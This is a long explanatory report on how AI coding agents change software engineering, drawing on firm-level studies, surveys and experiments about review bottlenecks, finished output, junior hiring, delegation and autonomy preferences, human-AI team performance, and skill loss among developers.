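People would still need to understand some of the code even if agents made every change. Somebody has to approve a change to how the shop handles refunds, and *Not All Agents Are Equal* identifies human attention as the scarce resource when agents produce more pull requests. Storey, a researcher cited in the study of review costs, argues that generative AI shifts debt more than it removes it. She distinguishes three kinds of debt: problems in the code, a team's loss of shared understanding, and missing records of why the software works as it does. Cleaner code helps least with the missing records. If refunds use last year's tax rate and the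 person who knew why has left, an agent can find the rule in seconds but can't work out from the code whether the shop still needs it.

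## From more code to finished software: evidence from firms

A firm that buys coding agents wants more finished software, but writing code is only one step in producing it. People also have to agree on what to build, and then review, test and release the code. If those steps take as long as before, faster coding may increase the firm's output only slightly.

### When one step gets faster

Suppose a new feature for the shop's website takes ten days: three to agree on what it should do, four to write the code, two to review it, and one to test and release it. Coding is 40 per cent of the total. If an agent makes coding twice as fast, the feature takes eight days, a saving of 20 per cent. In general, when a step that takes a share *p* of the time becomes *s* times as fast, the new total is

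$$(1-p) + \frac{p}{s}$$

of the old one. Even if coding took no time at all, the feature would still take six days.

The saving shrinks further if machine-written code is harder to review. If review takes three days instead of two, the feature takes nine days and half the saving is lost.

A firm may gain nothing at first from a coding agent if different people write and review its code. If its reviewers already handle as many changes as they can, ten a week, an agent that doubles the number of changes to twenty lengthens the review queue by ten a week without getting any more changes into the product. The firm benefits only when it speeds up review or moves people from writing code to reviewing it.

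### Code and finished work at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists, measured how much of the extra code becomes finished work. The August 2026 version of their paper covers 718 firms and about 700,000 workers, from January 2021 to March 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, and link each firm's code to its records in Jira, a system for tracking work.

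The firms adopted AI at different times, so the economists used the difference-in-differences method to compare those that already had it with those that did not yet. They argue that the timing depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots took, which had little to do with how fast a firm was growing. But a firm expecting a busy year might hurry its approvals, which would make the tools look more useful than they are.

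Chen and Stratton counted finished work in two ways: resolved Jira issues, which close once the code is in use, and completed "epics", which are whole projects or features. Early assistants that suggest code had small effects. Pull requests rose by 5 per cent and lines of code by 12 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. Agents had larger effects on code, and a November update, described by Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, found larger ones still:

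| Effect of adopting agents | 718 firms, data to March 2026 | 655 firms, data to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Commits | +20% | – |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | Not significant; a rise above 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline |

The August result is about what the shop example predicts. If a 30 per cent rise in lines of code meant that engineers coded 30 per cent faster, and coding was 40 per cent of the work, output would rise by about 10 per cent. The study could not have distinguished a gain of that size from no gain. It therefore supports the claim that output grew much less than code more strongly than the claim that output did not grow at all.

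The November estimate is above the earlier ceiling of 12 per cent. Agents improved between March and August, but the set of firms also changed, so the two columns don't isolate the effect of better models. Neither version covers models as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

Counting issues would miss an improvement if each issue had become bigger. Chen and Stratton checked this by predicting how long an engineer would need for each one, and found no change in the average. Jellyfish suggests other reasons why output might lag, such as engineers spending the time they save on extra testing or cleaning up old code. Some firms may also have kept agents away from their most valuable work. If these explanations are right, firms have gained more than the count of issues implies, though Jellyfish has a commercial interest in firms believing they need to measure more.

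### The queue for review

In the August version, code took longer to review after firms adopted agents. Reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In the November update, according to Woodruff, the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1 per cent. Changes waited about 60 per cent longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took about 59 per cent longer.

Hiring more reviewers would not quickly fix this, because reviewers need to know the code. Someone already familiar with the code did 82.8 per cent of the reviews, compared with the 17.2 per cent expected if reviewers were chosen at random. Firms instead seem to have moved existing staff from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 per cent, while labour spent on review rose by 43.4 per cent. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which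 suggests that reviewers were catching many of the extra faults, but the data don't include outages, so a few serious failures could have gone unnoticed.

Not every organisation reviews code more carefully after adopting agents. In the open-source projects that Awan studied, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened in projects without agents, so the agents were probably not the cause.

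One company set out to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 of its developers over 28 months. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, and automated review overtook human review. The share of changes merged and the share later undone both stayed about the same. This is evidence that a firm can let machines do much of the reviewing without an immediate rise in the share of changes it has to undo. It is weaker evidence about faults that take years to cause problems, such as a tax calculation copied into three pages.

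In a survey of 377 engineers and managers reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 45 per cent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Nearly half said their organisations relied on agents to review code those agents had written. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review and had a reason to want this result, but the firms' own records also show that review takes longer.

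### From lines of code to releases

A separate study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed code from more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to public release. MIT's business school publicised it in September 2026 in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, which reported that developers using AI wrote much more code but released only somewhat more software.

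The researchers combined public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used which tool. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They did not compare developers within the same year because those who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately. The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

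| Tool | Lines changed | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Agents working alongside a developer | 741% | 109% | 66% | 26% | 20% |
| Agents working alone | 658% | 34% | 72% | 14% | – |

Agents working alone could not publish releases, so the last cell is empty. The study's headline figures are 180 per cent more commits, 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases. These match the column sums, so they combine estimates from different developers in different years. Nobody observed one group of developers going from no AI to all three tools.

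The rise in releases, 20 per cent overall, also differed greatly between tools. Releases rose by 29 per cent among Claude Code users but hardly at all among users of the other two. Demirer and colleagues warn that Claude Code may have attracted more skilled developers, so the difference doesn't show that it is the better tool.

People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. To test how much this mattered, the researchers looked at two tools without AI. Developers who bought GitHub Pro had no lasting rise in commits, but commits rose 23 per cent among those who adopted Docker, which packages software to run on different machines. Busy periods could therefore explain part of the increase in commits with AI tools, but probably not most of it.

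#### How the gain shrinks

Demirer and colleagues modelled software as a chain of steps, each combining the output of the step before with human effort. They fitted the model to the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with the first step. If the output of one step becomes *g* times as large and human effort at the next step stays the same, the next step's output is multiplied by

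$$\left(0.75\,g^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}.$$

The exponent of −3 comes from an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human effort. A value below 1 means it cannot do so very easily. When the amount of code doubles, the next step's output rises by 43 per cent and the one after that by 25 per cent. Unlimited code would raise the next step's output by only 59 per cent, and output after all five steps from lines of code to releases by about 9 per cent.

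Agents working alongside developers raised releases by 20 per cent, more than this limit. If the model is roughly right, the agents must have helped with later steps too, which gives some support to the view that the bottleneck will ease as agents improve. But the model is very simple. It uses the same two fitted numbers at every step and assumes that developers don't shift their time towards the steps that hold them back, although developers at the firms in Chen and Stratton's study did shift their time in this way.

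#### More apps, but no more use

The researchers also found that Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. The total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. During 2025, the share of new apps that received fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

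Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps brought users little benefit, but the ratings only partly support this. If the number of new apps doubled while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 per cent, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise by a third. People also have limited time to look for apps, so a useful one may go unnoticed.

In the study, releases rose when coding became easier, and some of the new code may not have shipped yet. The interpretation in Quartz (2026) that writing code was never the bottleneck therefore goes too far. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Chen and Stratton, whose data include such companies, also found that finished work rose much less than code.

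### Fewer junior hires, few visible job losses

If firms need fewer engineers for the same output, they can cut staff or hire more slowly. Chen and Stratton could not attribute a significant change in employment to AI. For agents, their estimates rule out falls of more than 2.9 per cent in a firm's total workforce and more than 13.8 per cent in its engineering staff, so a loss of one engineering job in ten would be compatible with their data.

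*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) found a clearer effect on hiring in a study of GitHub Copilot at 5,414 multinational firms, which employ 38 per cent of US programmers. All already paid for GitHub and had regular contract reviews, scheduled before Copilot existed. Adding Copilot was easier during a review because the lawyers, security staff and buyers were already meeting. The review dates therefore led some firms to adopt Copilot earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

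A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than one still waiting for its review. Raymond and Dillon used this difference to estimate that Copilot reduced technical hiring by 29 per cent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. To illustrate the method, suppose that reviews lead 20 more firms in every 100 to buy Copilot, and that average hiring across all 100 falls by 6 per cent. If those 20 firms account for the whole fall, their hiring fell by about 30 per cent. The estimate assumes that reviews affected hiring only through Copilot. Consistent with this, reviews had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot's launch, or on the hiring of accountants afterwards.

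The fall was concentrated among junior engineers in jobs with a lot of coding. Firms that adopted AI because of a review hired roughly 40 per cent fewer junior software engineers, but about as many experienced ones. Individual trials often find that less experienced engineers gain most from AI, but if their main job is to write well-defined code, a tool that makes such code easier to produce also reduces the need to hire them.

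Firms did not dismiss more people, and their technical headcount did not change measurably in the first year. Sixteen fewer hires a quarter is 64 fewer a year, or 0.8 per cent of the study's typical workforce of 8,000. A change that small could easily go undetected in Chen and Stratton's test of total employment, so the two studies are compatible.

One of the two economists works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but the company has little reason to publicize a fall in junior hiring. The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions, so they provide little evidence about current agents. They also cover only large firms, and people these firms did not hire may have found work elsewhere.

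Crane and Soto (2026) found in *AI and Coder Employment* that US employment in programming-intensive jobs grew much more slowly after ChatGPT appeared. Slower growth in the industries that employ programmers did not explain the slowdown. But employment in these jobs was still growing, and a nationwide slowdown that roughly coincides with a new technology is weaker evidence of the technology's effects than Raymond and Dillon's comparison between firms.

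### The case that people will keep deciding and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, divide software work into deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI makes executing much cheaper, but that better models alone will not automate deciding or delivering.

The argument is strongest for work that depends on authority or responsibility as well as skill. When the shop's sales and accounts departments disagree about refunds, an agent can set out the options and predict what each would cost, but somebody with authority over both departments still has to choose. Somebody also has to accept the risk of releasing a change that could charge thousands of customers the wrong amount. A more capable agent might give better advice on both decisions, but the firm might still want people to make them.

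Narayanan and Kapoor also found no convincing case of mass layoffs caused by AI, even though software engineering has very capable AI, rapid adoption and few legal barriers. The payments company Block blamed AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. New York State asks companies that report mass layoffs whether AI was a reason. By late May 2026 only one had said yes, and its cuts affected 46 of about 25,000 workers.

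Companies fill in that form themselves, and some may prefer not to tick the box. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that slower hiring is a more likely effect than layoffs, which fits Raymond and Dillon's results. The lack of layoffs is therefore good evidence against claims that AI has already replaced engineers on a large scale, but it can't establish the "won't" in their title. That depends on whether firms will keep needing people for most of the deciding and delivering, and early evidence on automated review suggests that part of delivery can change quickly.

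### The case for wider replacement

People who expect agents to take over more of the job can point to firms where agents already do much of it. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) takes its figure from the company's securities filing. A company can face legal penalties for false statements in such a filing, which makes the figure more credible than a remark in an interview. But the figure measures the share of code, and engineers still direct and review the work. If coding is 40 per cent of delivery time, writing 90 per cent of the code accounts for at most 36 per cent of that time.

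According to the filing, the daily code contributed per engineer was also over 45 times the 2024 level. The amount of finished software may have grown far less. Demirer and colleagues found that the three kinds of tool together led to about 17 times as many changed lines of code but only 30 per cent more releases.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If this is accurate, agents are starting to make some of the decisions as well. However, Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and the company sells Claude. The increase may be more reliable than the figure for either month, if the models applied the same standard in both.

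Epoch AI provided outside evidence about OpenAI by examining the work of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three language models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each merged pull request, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It then added up the estimated hours for each day a contributor worked.

| Quarter | Contributor-days examined | At least 12 hours of unaided work | At least 24 hours |
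|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By the last quarter, the work done on one day in twelve would have taken an unaided engineer an estimated 24 hours or more. The rise began in 2026, which fits the arrival of better agents. On three days out of four, though, the estimate was still below 12 hours.

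Like METR's estimates from Claude Code sessions, these figures are only an upper limit on time saved. On a typical pull request, the judges' highest estimate was 2.5 times their lowest. OpenAI's engineers were also building the tool they were using, so they are probably better at directing it than most people.

*One Developer Is All You Need* describes a project outside the AI industry, at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco, to let people without an account sign documents digitally. The bank had planned for four people to work on it for six three-week periods. One engineer with four AI agents finished it in three periods, using an eighth of the planned labour. The engineer closely supervised an agent on the business rules and let another work alone on routine parts such as message queues. Testers found one defect before release, and nobody reported any afterwards.

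The comparison is with a plan for a four-person team, since no such team built the system. The engineer also took part in the research and had four years' experience with the bank's systems. Even so, three of the four planned team members did not work on the project, so the agents seem to have replaced people on many of its tasks.

The same project also supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Output per hour rose more than fivefold between the first period and the last, partly because the later work earned more points on the bank's scale. The bank needed fewer engineers, but a piece of work still took 15 to 20 days from start to finish because it had to wait for acceptance testing, an accessibility specialist's approval and other teams.

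### Results that would favour either view

How much software output grows depends heavily on whether review can speed up. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton's model predicts output will be 57.8 per cent higher by 2031 and then level off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding, the model predicts a rise of 341.4 per cent. These are simulations that extend recent trends for five years, so the gap between them is more informative than either number.

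Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if agents kept improving but finished work still lagged far behind pull requests, even at firms that had reorganised their teams and automated much of their review. It would also gain support if firms kept adding people to choose features and approve releases. In the November update, resolved issues rose by a little over a third as much as pull requests, so the gap could still narrow or widen considerably.

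The evidence would support wider replacement if finished work rose nearly as fast as code output while people spent fewer hours on each feature, including hours spent on decisions and review. Outages and later repairs would also have to stay level, since a firm can finish work faster by checking it less. Results from ordinary firms would be stronger evidence than results from AI companies, whose engineers know the tools unusually well.

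Employment figures alone can't show whether agents can replace engineers on particular tasks, because employment also depends on how much software customers want. If agents halve the labour needed for each feature, a firm still needs as many engineers as before when customers want twice as many features, but only half as many when demand is unchanged.

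## What engineers hand over, and how well people and machines work together

When a firm buys coding agents, its engineers largely decide which tasks to give them. They may consider how well an agent would do a task, but also whether they enjoy doing it themselves and who would be blamed for a mistake. Surveys of engineers are therefore good evidence of how they want to use agents, but weak evidence of what agents can do.

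### The tasks engineers want help with

Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025), in *AI Where It Matters*, surveyed developers at Microsoft in July 2025. They emailed 8,000 people and received 860 usable replies. The survey covered 20 kinds of task, and developers made four judgements about each task in the areas where they worked most:

- value: how much the task matters to the project or to their own goals
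- identity: how well it fits their interests, skills and idea of themselves as engineers
- accountability: how far they are responsible if it goes wrong
- demands: how much mental effort it takes

The table shows the percentage of developers who rated each of six tasks highly.

| Task | Value | Identity | Accountability | Demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 98 | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| System design | 98 | 91 | 88 | 91 |
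| Testing | 97 | 59 | 84 | 87 |
| Setting up work environments | 86 | 42 | 65 | 72 |
| Documentation | 85 | 31 | 69 | 79 |
| Mentoring | 69 | 70 | 62 | 67 |

Developers who gave a task higher ratings for value, accountability or demands were more open to AI support for it and used AI more. Those who identified more with a task were less open to AI support for it, but they also used AI more. For example, a programmer who loves coding may ask an assistant to explain an unfamiliar language and still object to it writing her program.

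All these links were modest. A rise of one standard deviation in identity went with a fall of 0.09 standard deviations in openness and a rise of 0.15 in use. Experience with AI tools was a stronger predictor than any of the four judgements, particularly of use (0.41).

The researchers then mapped the tasks by how much support developers wanted and how much they already used AI. Coding and testing were high on both, so the researchers advised toolmakers to improve existing tools. Operations work, such as monitoring servers, tended to be high on demand but low on use, which suggests an opening for new tools. System design, customer support and communication with clients were low on both. But these ratings are relative to the average task, so developers may still want a lot of help with a task rated "low".

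Smaller studies also find that engineers welcome help with routine work. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) followed 22 developers at the software company SAP for four days and found them most satisfied with AI on monotonous, repetitive and structured tasks. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found that core developers in open-source projects mainly gave agents documentation and testing tasks.

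Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) used the written answers from the Microsoft survey to identify 22 systems that developers wanted built (*To Copilot and Beyond*). Many would catch problems while an engineer is still making a change. Developers also set conditions for these systems: explicit limits on what they may do, a record of where their output came from, a warning when they are unsure, and no more access than they need.

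Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers wanted AI to take over the work surrounding their craft but not the craft itself, a pattern the researchers call "bounded delegation". Developers set this limit even on tasks they thought AI could plausibly do, so the researchers doubt that better models alone will change it. A survey taken at one moment can't establish that. Developers with more AI experience were already more open to AI support, and many more people have that experience now than in July 2025.

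### Wanting help and granting authority

An engineer can want a lot of help with a task without letting a machine make any of the decisions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes this difference by separating four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each can be automated to a different degree. An agent watching the shop's servers might collect the logs and diagnose a fault by itself, but wait for an engineer before restarting anything.

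For choosing and acting, they used a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the machine does everything and ignores the person. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, used a simpler scale of five levels, adapted from one by Endsley and Kiris. Three tasks at the shop might sit on the two scales like this:

| Task | The agent's part | The person's part | Level out of 10 | Level out of 5 |
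|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a refund rule | Recommends an option | Decides and writes the rule | 4 | 2 |
| Correcting the tax calculation | Writes the correction | Approves it before it takes effect | 5 | 3 |
| Updating a software library overnight | Installs the update, then reports it | Can undo it | 7 | 4 |

These levels describe how a team has arranged the work, and the team can change them. If the shop had excellent tests for its tax calculation, it might let the agent release a correction and report it afterwards.

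The 2026 autonomy study used the same survey as *AI Where It Matters*, so it is not independent confirmation. It covers the 448 developers who wrote enough about where they did and did not want AI, and it sorts 1,535 of their answers by the highest level of AI autonomy the developer would accept. The median was level 3, where the agent produces the work and a person must approve it. In 26 per cent of answers, developers would let AI go ahead without having to get approval. They accepted less autonomy for design, planning, mentoring and communication, where the median was level 2.

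The findings on accountability give the clearest reason to ask separately about openness to AI and how much authority to give it. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were more open to AI support in the first analysis, but less willing to let AI produce the work in the second. An engineer may well want a second opinion from AI on a change that could lose customers' money, but still insist on writing the change herself.

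Once AI was producing the work, accountability no longer predicted whether developers would let it proceed without their approval. Developers were less willing to do so when identity was stronger and more willing when demands were heavier. For a developer with a 50 per cent chance of allowing it, a rise of one standard deviation in identity would lower that chance to about 44 per cent, while the same rise in demands would raise it to about 55 per cent.

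Developers differed from each other far more than these figures suggest. The judgements, personal traits and kinds of work in the main model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy developers accepted. Adding stable differences between individuals raised this to 49 per cent. A manager who knows the average for testing therefore knows little about how much autonomy a particular tester will accept.

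A whole task may also need more than one level. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reports that developers mostly think about collaboration in terms of individual steps. The same engineer might let an agent search for the cause of the tax error without supervision but insist on approving every line of the fix.

### When a preference is a good reason to keep a task

Coding had the highest identity rating of all 20 tasks, and it is also among the tasks agents do best. One developer in the survey refused to let AI write code because "that's the part I enjoy and is the core of my work". This reason concerns what the developer wants from the job, not whose code would be better. Preference and ability sometimes agree, as they do for documentation. Few developers identify with it, and open-source projects accepted agents' documentation changes more often than their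 new features.

Enjoyment is a good reason for an engineer to keep a task if doing it keeps her able to judge an agent's work, or if losing it would drive good people away. This holds even if she is no better at the task than the agent. If she has nothing more to learn from the work and the agent does it equally well for less money, her employer may still let her keep it, but as a benefit the firm pays for.

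That benefit can be important. For *Out of Place in My Own Work*, Russo (2026) interviewed 21 software engineers about how AI tools had unsettled their sense of craft and belonging. Some of the effects concerned concentration, recognition by colleagues and the meaning they found in the work. The 21 interviews can't show how common these effects are, but they suggest that a firm comparing only speed and cost could miss something its engineers care about.

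Fear of blame is a sound reason for an engineer to keep a task when she must answer for a result that she has no practical way to check or undo. A faulty refund rule, for example, could pay thousands of customers the wrong amount before anyone noticed. Fear of blame is a poor reason when she could check the result fully in ten minutes, or when the agent makes fewer mistakes than she does but colleagues are more forgiving of hers. In that last case, the firm could change who answers for the agent's mistakes and give the agent the task.

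Engineers can also hand over too much, for equally poor reasons. Heavy demands made developers more willing to let AI make decisions, but an agent's decisions don't improve because developers have less time to check them. Choudhuri and colleagues recommend separating tiring work that teaches nothing from tiring work that builds judgement, because an overloaded team will be tempted to hand over both.

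### Together, or the better of the two alone

Most of the surveyed developers wanted to stay involved, either by doing the work with AI suggestions or by approving what AI produced. But an engineer and an agent together may not do better than either alone, because the engineer can reject a correct answer or approve a wrong one.

Suppose engineers sort bug reports correctly 70 per cent of the time and a program does so 85 per cent of the time. If engineers using the program reach 80 per cent, the program has helped them, but the firm would get better results from the program alone.

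Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from over 100 experiments in many fields. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

$$g = \frac{\text{average of the combination} - \text{average of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the second difference is a loss of about two points.

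The combinations showed performance losses on tasks that involved making decisions and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something. They also tended to gain when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. One likely reason is that a person who is better than the AI can tell which of its suggestions to ignore, while a person who is worse will overrule some that were right.

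Software work includes both creation tasks, such as writing a function, and decision tasks, such as approving a pull request. The reviewer may be worse at that decision than the AI. We can't tell from the 2024 finding how often this happens in software teams, and the finding is based mostly on older kinds of AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, which barely overlapped with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure is much less certain. Without eight unusual experiments, it was −0.20.

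This comparison is also slightly biased. When a person and a machine are about equally good, whichever scores higher in an experiment was probably a little lucky, and the combination is compared with that score. This would somewhat exaggerate the loss from combining them, though it matters little when one is much better than the other.

Combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work. This is promising, but the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways too, and the researchers ran many such comparisons without correcting for the added chance of false positives.

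Some experiments find that people working with AI do better than either alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), which did not test software tasks, people answering questions with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone and better than people alone, who got 55.5 per cent right. AI also helped people on questions that it could not answer by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers.

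#### A software test with all three arms

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested programmers alone, AI alone and the two together in *CentaurEval*. The tasks included vague requirements, diagrams, old code with little documentation and a lot of tedious programming. Forty-five students and recent graduates, all regular users of coding agents, each did two tasks with GitHub Copilot and two without AI, taking up to an hour per task.

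| Condition | Tasks solved | Hardest tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone (Claude Sonnet 4) | 0.67% | 0% |
| Programmer alone | 18.89% | 6.7% |
| Programmer with AI | 31.11% | 23.3% |

The programmers solved 28 of 90 tasks with AI and 17 of 90 without it. Fifty-one per cent said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed.

However, the researchers had kept only tasks that the models of mid-2025 almost always failed. The programmer was therefore bound to be the better of the two, so the result is close to an ordinary comparison of people with and without AI. It shows that a model can be very useful on tasks it can't finish alone, but not how common such tasks are in real software work. Luo and colleagues accept that the need for a person depends on the model, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

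Most other software trials, including METR's, don't test the AI working alone, so they can't show whether the engineer improved on what the agent would have done. At ISUCON, an unattended agent beat the runner-up's guided agents, but the teams' preparation differed too much for that result to settle the question.

Code review offers some evidence of how people and agents might divide the work. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that more than 95 per cent of the agents' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, while human reviewers also asked for explanations, discussed testing and passed on knowledge. The agents' suggestions, when adopted, increased code size and complexity more than people's suggestions did. An agent could therefore check every change for faults while a person decides which of its suggestions are worth the extra code. The study did not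 test whether this works better than review by the agent alone.

### Habits and skills after delegation

People who supervise a reliable machine may stop paying attention. Awan looked for signs of this among 669 developers and found no drop in effort after they adopted agents. Their testing got slightly better, and their pull request descriptions got longer.

This is reassuring about how much effort developers make, but longer descriptions may not mean that people documented more, because an agent can draft a long one in seconds. A developer can also keep up her usual amount of work while understanding less of the code.

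Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested understanding directly. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses. Half the design was an agent that edited the students' files, and the other half a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so that students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Neither group knew what would follow:

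1. Students answered questions about the code they had just submitted, including which functions it contained and what would happen if a line changed.
2. They then added features to their game, such as a reset button. Everyone used the limited chatbot for this.

The agent users built a more accurate first version and finished sooner, but they understood their code much less. Their advantage largely disappeared when they had to extend the code. Students who pasted in the instructions and accepted edits automatically tended to understand least. Users preferred the agent because it was quick and easy, even though they reported understanding less.

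After adjusting for the accuracy of the first version, Balepur and colleagues found that agent users did worse at extending it. That adjustment removes part of the agent's benefit, because the agent also improves the starting code. The fairer reading is that better code and poorer understanding roughly offset each other. Poor understanding might do more harm on a larger program, where an engineer must find her way around before changing anything.

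Developers can also learn less when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave AI assistance to randomly chosen developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. On average, these developers were not significantly faster than those without AI, and they did worse on a quiz about concepts, reading code and debugging. The gap in quiz scores was 0.74 standard deviations, which would put a typical AI user below about three quarters of the group without AI. Anthropic, which sells coding agents, publicised the result despite having little commercial reason to want it.

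How people used the AI seems to affect how much they learned. In the same trial, developers who asked questions and engaged with the answers learned more than those who delegated the work. But they chose their own approach, so the keener learners may simply have asked more questions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar split in other trials. In one with 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without it, by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gains were concentrated among those who used it to explain concepts.

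*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025, fits this pattern. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those who had made the rosters for the main student programming contests. Those contests ban AI, so their entrants had a reason to make sure they could still solve problems without it.

In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2 per cent of practitioners said AI had helped them learn significantly, and the same share named loss of skill as a problem. These are impressions and may be wrong, since engineers have misjudged even their own speed with AI.

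Loss of skill matters most where a person still has to approve the result. An engineer who no longer writes tax calculations can do without that skill if good tests catch every error, but she still needs to understand the calculations if her team relies on her to notice a wrong rule. New engineers usually gain that understanding from small, well-defined fixes, which are also the easiest tasks to give to an agent. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest keeping some of this work as practice. A junior engineer will then sometimes spend an afternoon on a fix an agent could have made in minutes.

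## How to decide whether to automate a task

A firm that keeps some small fixes as practice for junior engineers still has to decide which of its other work to automate. Researchers have published methods for dividing work between people and machines since 1951. The older methods compare the abilities of people and machines or describe which tasks suit machines, and agents have made parts of them outdated. Newer methods focus on how hard it is to check the machine's result, which for software is now often harder to judge than whether the machine can do the task.

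### What people and machines do better

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control in the United States. It included a list of eleven abilities, six on which people did better and five on which machines did:

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint lights and sounds | Responding quickly, with smooth and precise force |
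| Recognising patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deduction, including calculation |
| Reasoning from examples to general rules | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

Fitts and his colleagues added that they could not foresee what machines people would build. Machines have since caught up on much of the left-hand column. A language model learns general patterns from examples and can recall facts from a vast amount of text. Agents also improvise to some extent, as the ISUCON runner-up's agents did when they measured one design and replaced it with another. But the models in Epoch AI's tests tended to stick with their first attempt, so a task that needs several fresh starts may still suit a person better. It also still matters whether a task needs judgement,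 especially when that judgement depends on things nobody wrote down, such as which customers complained the last time the shop changed its refund rule.

The list is hard to apply to a whole task, because most tasks need several of these abilities. Correcting the tax calculation requires pattern recognition to find the fault, deduction to fix it and judgement to notice that the rule may be wrong. The list also doesn't help when people and machines are both good at something, which is now common in programming. Fitts later called it somewhat misleading.

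The report's advice about monitoring has held up better. It warned that people who watch an automatic system with little else to do become bored and inattentive, and may not understand the situation well enough to take over when the system fails. An engineer who spends all day approving an agent's changes faces the same risk. The report recommended having machines check people instead.

### Eight signs of a suitable task

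Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, looked at the features of the task itself. They had mainly supervised learning in mind, in which a system learns from examples paired with the right answers. Their eight criteria have aged very unevenly:

| A task suits machine learning if | Does this still separate software tasks in 2026? |
|---|---|
| It turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs | Partly: language models accept loose requests but do worse when details are missing |
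| Large sets of worked examples exist | Mainly for controllers and prediction models that a firm trains itself |
| Its goals are clear and feedback shows how well a result meets them | Yes, strongly |
| It needs no long reasoning or wide background knowledge | Long reasoning matters much less; unwritten local knowledge still matters |
| Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision | Less for code, which people can read, than for a trained network |
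| Some errors are tolerable | Yes, unless a cheap check catches them |
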